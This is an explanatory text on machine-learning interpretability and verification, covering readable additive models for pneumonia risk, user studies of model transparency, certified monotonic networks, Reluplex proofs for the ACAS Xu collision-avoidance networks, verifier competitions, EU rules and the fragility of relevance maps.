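The additive model with pairs had the highest AUC for pneumonia, although all five models were close. The comparison doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana and colleagues report that the earlier networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset. That would put them roughly level with the additive model. Making the model readable therefore seems to have reduced its accuracy little, if at all.

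The graphs also describe exactly how an additive model computes a prediction, according to *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022). The same paper says that adding terms for pairs of features improves accuracy but makes the model somewhat harder to read, because a heat map is harder to take in than a curve.

### Reading a patient's risk

The score is in *log odds*, which convert to a probability by the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so a positive value raises the risk above the baseline and a negative value lowers it. Caruana and colleagues give −2.197 as the baseline score for a death rate of 10%. The age graph contributes −0.27 below the age of 50 and +0.35 at 86, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If every other term contributes zero, we can calculate the following risks by hand:

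| Patient | Score | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 40 | −2.197 − 0.27 = −2.467 | 7.8% |
| Aged 86 | −2.197 + 0.35 = −1.847 | 13.6% |
| Aged 40, very high fever | −2.467 + 1 = −1.467 | 18.7% |
| Aged 86, very high fever | −1.847 + 1 = −0.847 | 30.0% |

The fever multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7 at either age, but it raises the probability of death by 11 percentage points for the younger patient and 16 for the older one. A reader who treats the graphs as adding probabilities will therefore misjudge the risk.

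The additive model learned the asthma rule too. Suppose, for illustration, that the asthma graph contributes −0.3 and that a 40-year-old with asthma and no fever has a predicted risk of 5.9%. If an expert changes the contribution to zero, the risk becomes 7.8%, and at +0.3 it becomes 10.3%. The edit takes seconds and doesn't change the other graphs. But the expert has to choose the right value from medical knowledge, because the data contain few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care.

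### What reading found and what it could miss

Caruana and colleagues knew about the asthma rule before they trained the model, so finding it again is weak evidence that reading a model reveals unknown faults. Two other graphs are better evidence, because they showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which the 1990s project hadn't noticed. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, and proposed removing or editing both terms if an investigation confirmed it.

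The heart-rate graph revealed missing data. It was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and the researchers found no recorded values in that range. Hospital staff had apparently considered those rates normal and entered zero instead, as they had for 91% of patients.

Nobody had specified in advance that chest pain must not lower risk or that normal heart rates must appear in the data, so a verifier would have had nothing to check. These faults were found by reading the graphs, which looked wrong to a person who knew some medicine.

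But a model can also be dangerous when its graphs look right. If intensive care had been a little less effective, asthmatic patients might have died as often as everyone else. The asthma graph would then have been flat, and a doctor could easily have concluded that asthma doesn't matter. The hospital would still have sent home people who needed treatment. Caruana and colleagues didn't test how many such faults clinicians would notice, and no graph can prove that the model is safe for new patients, especially at a hospital with a different admissions policy.

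Larger models are also harder to read. The readmission model in the table, which predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by how much each contributes to a particular patient's score. They show the top six terms, mostly counts of earlier hospital stays, for a patient with a predicted risk of 93%. These six add about 1.5 to the score, which is only about 30% of the roughly 5 points needed to raise the risk from the average of 8.9% to 93%. Their graphs give a doctor a useful summary of the patient but are a poor way to search for a faulty term.

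### Different curves that fit equally well

Even an exact description of a model can mislead people about the disease. Suppose that two laboratory results, *u* and *v*, are equal for every patient in the data. The following three scores then make identical predictions:

2*u*  *u* + *v*  3*u* − *v*

In the first score *v* is irrelevant, in the second it raises the risk, and in the third it appears to protect the patient. The data give no reason to prefer any of the three, but they give different results for a new patient with *u* = 1 and *v* = 0, whose scores are 2, 1 and 3.

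Real features are rarely identical, but strongly correlated ones cause a milder version of this problem. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared methods of training additive models and found that equally accurate models could have different or even contradictory graphs. Models that used only a few features could miss patterns in the data and treat rare groups of patients unfairly. Depending on the training method, the graphs also range from smooth curves to staircases, and some are harder to read than others, according to *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024).

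Correlated features also make the model harder to edit. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining will change some of the remaining graphs. If engineers dropped asthma and retrained, part of its apparent benefit could move to chronic lung disease, where it would be harder to recognise. Editing the asthma graph after training avoids this, but doesn't remove any of the effect that is already in the lung-disease graph.

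### Whether readable models help their users

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether lay people use a model better when they can see how it works. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight features, but both versions made the same predictions for almost every apartment, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

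In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and were then tested on twelve more. For each apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were clearly the best at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow the model more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

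The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. Participants who could see the weights corrected this error less than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave the same result.

The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. In the fourth, with 800 people, it returned, except among people warned that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the weights probably overloaded people with information and distracted them from the odd combination of rooms. They suggest flagging unusual cases and hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them.

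Those participants were lay people using a linear model, so the results may not carry over to doctors reading curves. Two later studies used additive models, again with non-specialists. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals. Of those who had to choose whether to rely on the model, 63.9% did so after seeing its curves and 60.2% without them. Average errors were 108.8 bicycles with the curves and 115.9 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Letting people adjust the predictions by up to 50 bicycles raised the share who chose the model much more, from 51.1% to 73.9%.

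Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, came closer to testing whether people can find a model's faults. They trained an additive model on too little data, so some of its curves were implausible, such as one showing bicycle demand rising in strong winds. In a pilot with 42 people, participants made smaller errors than the model (99 bicycles against 121). They correctly identified the range where a curve was badly wrong about 33% of the time, which was better than the 17% expected from guessing but meant they still missed most of the faults. Everyone saw the curves and received feedback during practice, so the pilot can't show how much the curves helped.

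### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. As Bohlen and colleagues summarise her reasoning, an explanation fitted after training is only approximate, which adds uncertainty, whereas people can examine an interpretable model directly. The pneumonia results support her argument, since the readable model was about as accurate as the alternatives and its graphs exposed faults that could have killed patients. In a keynote talk, Caruana (2017) argued that even a medical model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95, would be unsafe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

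The experiments on apartment prices seriously challenge the assumption that readable models lead to better decisions, though they weren't a reply to Rudin. If seeing a model's weights makes people less likely to catch its mistakes, a hospital that adopts a readable model could get worse decisions from its staff. Doshi-Velez and Kim raise another objection, using the example of aircraft collision avoidance, that a well-validated system may need no explanation.

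I think the challenge applies mainly to people who consult a model case by case. 

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the misleading apartments by reading their own model's weights and noticing how much extra bathrooms raised its predicted prices. They say this would have been harder with a black box. Experts who audit a model before anyone uses it have time to look for such faults, so Rudin's argument is much stronger for them than for a doctor with a patient waiting.

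### Adding a guarantee

A hospital that has found the asthma fault may want to ensure that it doesn't return when engineers retrain the model. It could require that asthma never lower the predicted risk. This is a *monotonicity* requirement, like the credit model's rule about income. In symbols, with "rest" standing for all the other features, a model *f* is monotone increasing in a feature *x* if:

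*f*(*x*, rest) ≤ *f*(*x*′, rest) whenever *x* ≤ *x*′, for every possible value of the rest

In an additive model without pairs, anyone can check this by seeing whether the feature's graph ever falls. Pairs make the check harder, because one has to add the feature's graph and its heat maps before drawing a conclusion. For example, the age graph for pneumonia mostly rises, but the heat map for age and cancer falls with age among cancer patients.

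Graphs of single features aren't enough to explain a neural network. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) trained a network on criminal records to predict reoffending. For one person's record, the predicted risk rose when any one of four features, such as the number of earlier convictions, increased and the others stayed fixed. Yet the researchers found a combination of lower values on those features that gave a higher predicted risk.

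Engineers can make a network monotonic by allowing only positive weights, because the output then can't fall when an input rises. In *MonoNet*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2019) did this for the later layers of a network, so each unit in a chosen hidden layer always pushes the output in one direction. They argue that this lets a person reason about one unit at a time, though the person still has to work out what the unit responds to. Making every weight in a ReLU network positive restricts it more than monotonicity requires. The curve can't become less steep as an input rises, so the network can't represent a risk that rises and then levels off, as the risk from age does.

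Liu and colleagues instead train an ordinary network and then try to prove that it is monotone. A network with one ReLU unit shows what they have to prove:

score = 2*x* − 3 · max(0, *x* + *y* − 2.5)

For each increase of 1 in *x*, the score rises by 2 while the unit is off and falls by 1 while it is on. If *x* and *y* both lie between 0 and 1, their sum never exceeds 2, so the unit stays off and the score is monotone in *x*. If they can go up to 2, the unit can switch on, and the score is no longer guaranteed to be monotone in *x*.

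With many units, the verifier must find the lowest rate of change that any achievable pattern of on and off units can produce. Liu and colleagues write this as a *mixed-integer linear program*, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unit gets a variable that is 0 when it is off and 1 when it is on, and linear inequalities tie the variable to the inputs. If the solver shows that the lowest rate is at least zero, the network is provably monotone over the whole range of inputs. If the proof fails, the training procedure increases a penalty on falling outputs and tries again.

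Verifying a two-layer network with 100 hidden units took less than four seconds on a 48-core computer. An exact solution becomes impractical with around 1,000 whole-number variables, so for deeper networks the researchers prove separately that each pair of layers is monotone. This guarantees that the whole network is monotone, but some monotone networks fail the test. The certified networks weren't necessarily readable. In one, 42,972 of 100,000 paths had a negative effect, even though the network as a whole was monotone.

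The loss of accuracy depends partly on the method. On the reoffending data, the certified network was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 67.3% for a network of the same size with non-negative weights. But the main comparisons include only monotone models, so they don't show how much monotonicity itself reduces accuracy. In a small test on pairs of handwritten digits, networks with and without monotone constraints on two internal units were almost equally accurate. Liu and colleagues expect a constraint to improve predictions on new data if it matches the real pattern.

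### When the monotone rule is wrong

A layperson can easily understand the rule "asthma never lowers the predicted risk". But the rule contradicts the pneumonia data, so imposing it would probably reduce measured accuracy. The test patients received the same intensive care as the training patients, and a model that ignored the effect of that care would predict their deaths less accurately. This loss of accuracy wouldn't be a good reason to abandon the rule.

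The rule may also be too weak. Training would probably flatten the asthma graph, since a flat line is the closest permitted fit to a falling one. The model would then satisfy the rule by ignoring asthma, although asthmatic patients are at much higher risk if they stay out of hospital. Some of asthma's apparent benefit could also still lower the predicted risk through chronic lung disease, which the rule doesn't cover.

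Other reasonable-sounding monotone rules are false. Both low and very high body temperatures raise the risk of dying from pneumonia, so no monotone rule for temperature is right. In the readmission data, a few recent outpatient visits raise the risk of returning to hospital, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lower it. Caruana and colleagues explain that many patients with that many visits are on dialysis and already receive regular care.

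Treatment lowers the recorded risk for both dialysis and asthma patients, but only the asthma pattern needs correcting. The readmission model predicts what will happen while the usual care continues, so it should include the benefit of that care. The pneumonia model would help decide who receives care. A proof of monotonicity can't show which pattern needs correcting, because that depends on how the hospital will use the prediction.

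## An aircraft collision-avoidance network with proved properties

A proof that a network is monotone establishes one simple rule over a whole range of inputs. Engineers also want to prove rules for particular situations, such as "never report that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead". Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* how to prove such rules for networks that choose manoeuvres for unmanned aircraft. They regarded large networks as incomprehensible to humans, and their method doesn't require anyone to understand the network.

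### Replacing a table with networks

ACAS Xu is the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X family for unmanned aircraft. It tracks another aircraft, the *intruder*, and gives its own aircraft one of five horizontal advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees per second). The choice depends on the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, both aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

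Engineers first computed the advisories by dynamic programming, which scores every option in every situation by its later consequences, in this case collisions and needless alerts. The resulting table was hundreds of gigabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that thinning the table by a factor of 180 still left 600 million numbers, or more than 2 gigabytes. Certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive, and to run on existing ones, the advisories would have to fit in less than about 120 megabytes.

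Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes chose a different advisory from the table in more than 6% of situations. A neural network needed only 2.4 megabytes. Julian and colleagues trained it with a heavier penalty for errors that could change which advisory had the best score. With this penalty, the network reproduced 90–94% of the table's turn advisories, up from 72–74%. In simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures because its scores vary smoothly between the table's grid points.

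To speed up the calculation, engineers later replaced the single network with 45 small ones, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each takes the other five quantities as inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 ReLU units, and outputs a score for each advisory, with the lowest score being the best. The 45 networks were an early prototype and take up less than 3 megabytes in total.

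A computer can check a table entry by entry, but a network produces scores across a continuous space, so it's impossible to test every point. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still produce a dangerous advisory between the simulated points.

### One rule in words and in inequalities

One of the rules that Katz and colleagues tested is that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, "clear of conflict" is not the best-scored advisory. To make this precise, they gave each input a range:

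| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the intruder (0 is straight ahead) | −0.06 to 0.06 radians |
| Heading of the intruder (π is directly opposite) | at least 3.10 radians |
| Own speed | at least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second |

For every input in these ranges, at least one of the four turns must have a lower score than "clear of conflict". A verifier looks for a violation, which is an input in the ranges for which

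score(clear) ≤ score(turn) for all four turns.

If no such input exists, the rule holds.

The inequalities cover far fewer situations than the sentence does. At these speeds the aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so at a distance of 1,800 feet they are less than a second apart. Even a strong turn would change the heading by less than 3 degrees in that time. The rule doesn't cover the same head-on approach from three miles away, when a turn would be far more useful.

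### How Reluplex decides

The limits on the inputs, the weighted sums inside the network and the violation are all linear equations or inequalities. The *simplex method*, a standard algorithm, can find values that satisfy a whole set of these, or show that there are none. Only the ReLU units don't fit. But a unit with weighted sum *z* and output *r* has just two cases, and both are linear:

on: *z* ≥ 0 and *r* = *z*  off: *z* ≤ 0 and *r* = 0

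A program could run the simplex method on every combination of cases, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex delays choosing between cases by treating *z* and *r* as separate variables whose values may at first be inconsistent. It then repairs one broken condition at a time, although each repair may break another. It *splits* a unit only after repairing it five times. Splitting means solving the problem once with the unit on and once with it off.

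The program also keeps tightening the limits on each variable. If the limits show that *z* must be positive, the unit is on and needs no split. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to determine whether all the others were on or off.

### A network with two units

The small network that Katz and colleagues use as an example has one input *x*, two units and an output *y*:

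*z*₁ = *x*  *z*₂ = −*x*  *y* = *r*₁ + *r*₂

If *x* is positive, only the first unit is on, and if *x* is negative, only the second is. The output is therefore the size of *x* without its sign. Suppose that someone proposes the rule "if *x* is between 0 and 1, *y* is below 0.5". Reluplex looks for an *x* in that range with *y* at least 0.5, starting with every variable at zero:

| Step | *x* | *z*₁ | *r*₁ | *z*₂ | *r*₂ | *y* | What is still wrong |
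|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | *y* must be at least 0.5 |
| Raise *y* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | *y* must equal *r*₁ + *r*₂ |
| Raise *r*₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | *r*₁ must equal max(0, *z*₁) |
| Raise *z*₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | *z*₁ must equal *x* |
| Raise *x* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | *z*₂ must equal −*x* |
| Lower *z*₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

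The rule is false, and *x* = 0.5 is a counterexample. The program found it without splitting either unit.

A true rule can take more work to prove. An example is "if *x* is between −1 and 1, *y* is below 1.5". Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, but from these limits we can only conclude that *y* is at most 2. We can then split the first unit into two cases. If it is on, *x* is at least 0, so the second unit is off and *y* = *x*. If it is off, *x* is at most 0 and *y* = −*x*. In both cases *y* is at most 1, so the rule holds. Splitting the first unit also determined the state of the second, so the program didn't have to check all four combinations.

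### What Katz and colleagues proved

They tested ten rules, some on most of the 45 networks and others on only one:

| Rule | Networks | Proved | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear" score stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| Same situation: "clear" is never the worst-scored advisory | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
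| Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Intruder far away: "clear" (two rules, one network each) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Intruder near, previous advisory "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

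Altogether, the checks produced 130 proofs, 36 violations and 5 timeouts. Checking the head-on rule took an average of 11 minutes per network, while the 41 proofs about the threshold took four and a half days in total.

Two of the rules were violated, for different reasons. In the last row of the table, the network did not match the lookup table. Simulations had already shown this mismatch, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. But they accepted the 35 violations of the "worst-scored" rule. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may give "clear of conflict" a poor score even when the intruder is far away. The verifier worked correctly in both cases, but people still had to decide whether the network or the rule was wrong.

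Katz and colleagues also tested one network's robustness around five input points. Changing each input value by up to 0.1 could not alter the advisory at three of the points, but a change of 0.05 could alter it at a fourth.

### Why no verifier is always fast

Deciding whether any input breaks a rule is NP-complete, like finding the closest input that changes a network's answer. Katz and colleagues prove this using 3-SAT, the famously difficult problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C".

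A single ReLU unit can represent a clause. If each of the three parts has the value 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false, the clause becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − (sum of the three parts))

This equals 0 when all three parts are false and 1 when at least one is true. A few more units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. For a list of 20 clauses, the network can add up the 20 results, and a verifier can check whether the total can reach 20. The total can reach 20 only if some choice of values satisfies every clause. A verifier that always answered quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which nobody knows how to do. This result concerns the worst case, so verifiers can still be fast on many useful networks.

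### Verifiers in 2026

The leading verifiers now rely on *linear bound propagation*, which encloses each ReLU between straight lines and uses them to calculate limits on the output. In the two-unit network, with *x* between −1 and 1, the first unit's output is never above (1 + *x*)/2 and the second's is never above (1 − *x*)/2. These two bounds add up to 1, so *y* is at most 1, which proves the rule about 1.5 without any split. When the limits are too loose, the verifier splits the problem and calculates new limits for each part.

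An annual competition runs verifiers on the same problems on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that 8 teams competed on 16 main sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the next round had 13 tools and 24 main sets. The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

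| Networks in the 2026 competition | Type | Parameters | What the verifier has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Fully connected | 13,000 | The ten rules |
| Small vision transformers | Transformer with convolutions | 68,000–76,000 | Does the label survive small pixel changes? |
| Aircraft maintenance | Convolutional | 60,000–262,000 | Is the estimated lifetime of a part robust, monotone and in the expected range? |
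| Electricity grid | ReLU with trigonometric functions | 4,000–680,000 | Do the predictions nearly respect the grid's limits? |
| CIFAR-100 images | Residual | 2.5–3.8 million | Does the label survive small pixel changes? |
| VGGNet16 | Convolutional | 138 million | Does the label survive changes to one or more pixels? |

ACAS Xu still provides 186 of the problems. Each now has a time limit of 116 seconds, whereas some of the original runs took days.

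The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGGNet16 problems change only a single pixel, so they exclude most of the network's possible behaviour. The transformers are tiny because the people who proposed them shrank them to make verification feasible.

The 94% figure also depends on which problems people submitted. Some submitters removed the easiest cases, while others set short time limits. A larger test, which supplied one of the problem sets, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers, with up to 1,000 seconds per question. α,β-CROWN timed out on 5% of the questions overall and on 14% for one of the networks, although all six had been trained for certified robustness.

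### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

A proof about a network normally assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. For example, in the common 32-bit number format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore compute different outputs for the same network, and a property proved for exact arithmetic may not hold on the aircraft's computer.

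The verifier, Reluplex, also uses rounded numbers, because exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps and rebuilt the equations if it exceeded a millionth. They state that these checks increase confidence in the results but don't guarantee them, so the results are slightly weaker than strict proofs.

Earlier rounds of the competition accepted counterexamples that slightly violated a rule's conditions, so one tool could prove a rule while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the conditions exactly, and the organisers ran the network on a fixed set of software to check its output. They acknowledge that this reference output is rounded, so a case very close to the boundary could still give a different result on another system.

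Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, the fourth-placed tool 94 times and an unfinished newcomer 955 times. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, mostly running Claude Opus 4.8. A tool with no recorded errors may still have bugs, because a false proof is usually detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. The organisers therefore include some problems with known answers, among them 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas. In the longer term, they want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

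### Rules that nobody wrote

None of the ten rules requires the networks to choose the same advisory as the table they replaced. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the table. The networks agreed with the table 92% to 99% of the time when its advisory was "clear of conflict", but only 57% to 70% of the time when it was a turn.

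This result is worrying, but it may exaggerate the networks' errors. The tables in this comparison hold about 450 million situations, whereas Julian and colleagues describe a table with 120 million, so the networks probably learned from a different version. A disagreement also isn't necessarily dangerous, since a weak left turn may work as well as a strong one.

Boniol and colleagues also checked the ten rules on the table itself, and several failed. One of the rules requires "strong right" when an intruder approaches from the left. Katz and colleagues had proved it for the single network that handles a previous "clear of conflict" and no remaining vertical separation. In the table, the rule holds after "clear of conflict" but not after a weak or strong right turn. The original proof may be correct, but it does not extend to ACAS Xu as a whole.

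To make these checks, Boniol and colleagues converted the table into *binary decision diagrams*, which are like decision trees except that identical branches merge. The diagrams take up about 12 megabytes and reproduce every advisory in the table exactly. A program can check any such rule on them exactly, but the code generated from them is 1.5 million lines long, which makes them a very clear case of functional transparency without interpretability. The diagrams store only the chosen advisory, not the scores, so they can't yet handle encounters with several intruders.

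### The rest of the aircraft

A collision also depends on the sensors, on the aircraft's response to each advisory, and on what the intruder does. None of the ten rules states that aircraft that follow the advisories won't collide, and Katz and colleagues leave this for future work.

A proved rule can fail even before the aircraft starts to turn. Because the sensors are imperfect, ACAS Xu doesn't use the scores for a single estimate of the situation. It considers several possible situations, weights them by how likely they are, and averages their scores. Suppose that there are two equally likely situations, with these scores (made up for illustration, and leaving out the strong turns):

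| | Clear | Weak left | Weak right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation A | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Situation B | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The best advisory is the one with the lowest score. "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score in either situation, but it has the lowest average score, so the system would choose it. The aircraft would then fly straight on, even though a proof that the network never prefers "clear of conflict" in these situations would be correct. Adding up scores for several intruders, one of the methods that Julian and colleagues describe, can have the same effect.

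### Whether reliability is enough

Doshi-Velez and Kim gave aircraft collision avoidance as an example of a system that needs no explanation. Several philosophers have defended the idea that people can justifiably trust something reliable without understanding it. Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on this kind of trust. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argued that the concept of interpretability is unclear, and that people can often achieve the goals behind it, such as detecting discrimination, by other means.

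Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) argue that an algorithm has to be a reliable process for a doctor to be justified in believing its output. Evidence of reliability can include testing, the algorithm's record of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They add that a doctor who has this justification still has to decide whether acting on the output is right for the patient.

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, makes the bolder claim that being able to run a model at will is necessary and sufficient for trust, and that interpretability is neither. Shen treats trust as a prediction about whether a model will fulfil a "contract", which specifies the tasks and inputs that matter to the user. The evidence for this prediction consists of "behavior certificates", such as test results or proofs. For example, heart patients check their pulse after receiving a pacemaker, but gradually come to trust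 the device as it keeps working.

The ACAS Xu proofs support part of this view. They are evidence about behaviour, and nobody had to understand the networks to obtain them. But running the networks wouldn't have produced the proofs, because trials can't cover every input. Such a proof requires access to every weight in the network, although only a program, in this case Reluplex, has to read them.

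Critics can reply that a contract covers only what people thought to include. Shen concedes that interpretability helps when a contract is incomplete, but would rather put the effort into writing better contracts. That is good advice, but it doesn't help with faults nobody has imagined, like those researchers found by reading the pneumonia model's graphs.

How serious this objection is depends on what else people can compare the model with. Boniol and colleagues found where the networks' outputs differ from the table's without looking inside a network, because the table gives an answer for every situation on its grid. The doctors had no such table, and their test data contained the same misleading pattern as their training data. Reliability is therefore a much better basis for trust in ACAS Xu than in the pneumonia model. But comparing the networks with the table can't reveal a fault they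 share.

### Two separate duties in European rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for both kinds of evidence. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA defines *learning assurance* as systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model is robust and performs well enough on new data. It separately requires explainability, which means giving people understandable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, and it distinguishes what engineers need from what a pilot needs in flight.

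Verifiers can contribute to learning assurance. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a report on this use of formal methods in 2023. Collins also supplied the aircraft-maintenance networks in the competition. One rule for these networks is that a monotonic shift in a sensor reading must move the estimated remaining life of a part in the expected direction. A proof of that rule wouldn't meet the explainability requirement, because a mechanic couldn't learn from it why the estimate for a particular pump was low.

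The EU's AI Act also separates the two goals. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against adversarial examples where relevant. The two articles overlap on robustness, because the instructions that Article 13 requires must state the level that the provider has tested.

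Neither duty applies yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as the *National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Even then, the two articles won't apply directly to a system like ACAS Xu. For civil aviation, the Act only requires EU lawmakers to take them into account when they write aviation rules about AI.

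## Relevance maps that change when the prediction does not

The usual way to give someone reasons for a network's output is a *relevance map*, which scores how much each input contributed to it. For a photograph, software draws the scores as a heat map over the pixels. Software can produce these maps for almost any network, but between 2017 and 2019 several groups of researchers found that a change to the photograph too faint to see could rearrange the map without changing the prediction.

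### How software assigns relevance

A network with two inputs and two hidden ReLU units is enough to compare the main methods:

*z*₁ = 3*a* − 4*b*  *z*₂ = *a*  output = max(0, *z*₁) + max(0, *z*₂)

At *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, both units have the value 2, so both are on and the output is 4.

A *gradient map* uses the rate at which the output changes with each input. While both units are on, the output equals 4*a* − 4*b*, so the gradient is (4, −4). Multiplying each rate by its input gives 8 for *a* and −4 for *b*, which add up to the output. *Integrated gradients* refines this method by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a reference input, such as a black image, to the actual input, then multiplying the average by the change in each input. Both units stay on between (0, 0) and (2, 1), so the result is again 8 and −4.

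*LIME* (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains a prediction without access to the network's weights. It generates random inputs near the original input, runs the network on them, and fits a simple model, such as a linear formula, to the results. If every sample lies within 0.4 of (2, 1), the formula's weights are 4 and −4. A somewhat wider sample also includes inputs where the first unit is off and the output is *a*, which pulls the formula's weights towards 1 and 0.

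*SHAP* (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It measures how much the output changes when a feature joins the others, and averages this over all combinations of the other features. If an absent feature counts as zero, the small network gives these outputs:

| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| *a* only | 8 |
| *b* only | 0 |
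| Both | 4 |

Adding *a* raises the output by 8 without *b* and by 4 with it, so *a* scores the average, 6. Adding *b* changes the output by 0 without *a* and by −4 with it, so *b* scores −2. These scores also add up to 4, but they differ from the 8 and −4 above. The two methods measure different things, so neither pair of scores is wrong.

When a model has many features, trying every combination for SHAP is impractical, so software approximates the average. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) attributes some of SHAP's instability to this approximation, which is sensitive to correlated features and to the choice of samples. LIME draws new random inputs each time it runs, so it can give different explanations for the same prediction.

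### Small changes, different maps

Gradients have no such randomness, but they can change abruptly. In the small network, the inputs (1.77, 1.32) and (1.75, 1.32) give outputs of 1.80 and 1.75. Between them, *z*₁ falls from 0.03 to −0.03, so the first unit switches off and the gradient changes from (4, −4) to (1, 0). By this measure, *b* matters as much as *a* at the first input but not at all at the second.

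Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, produced the same effect on 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They allowed each pixel to change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A program altered each photograph step by step to change its map as much as possible, and kept only versions that the network still gave the original label. In one example, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the map highlighted a cloud above it.

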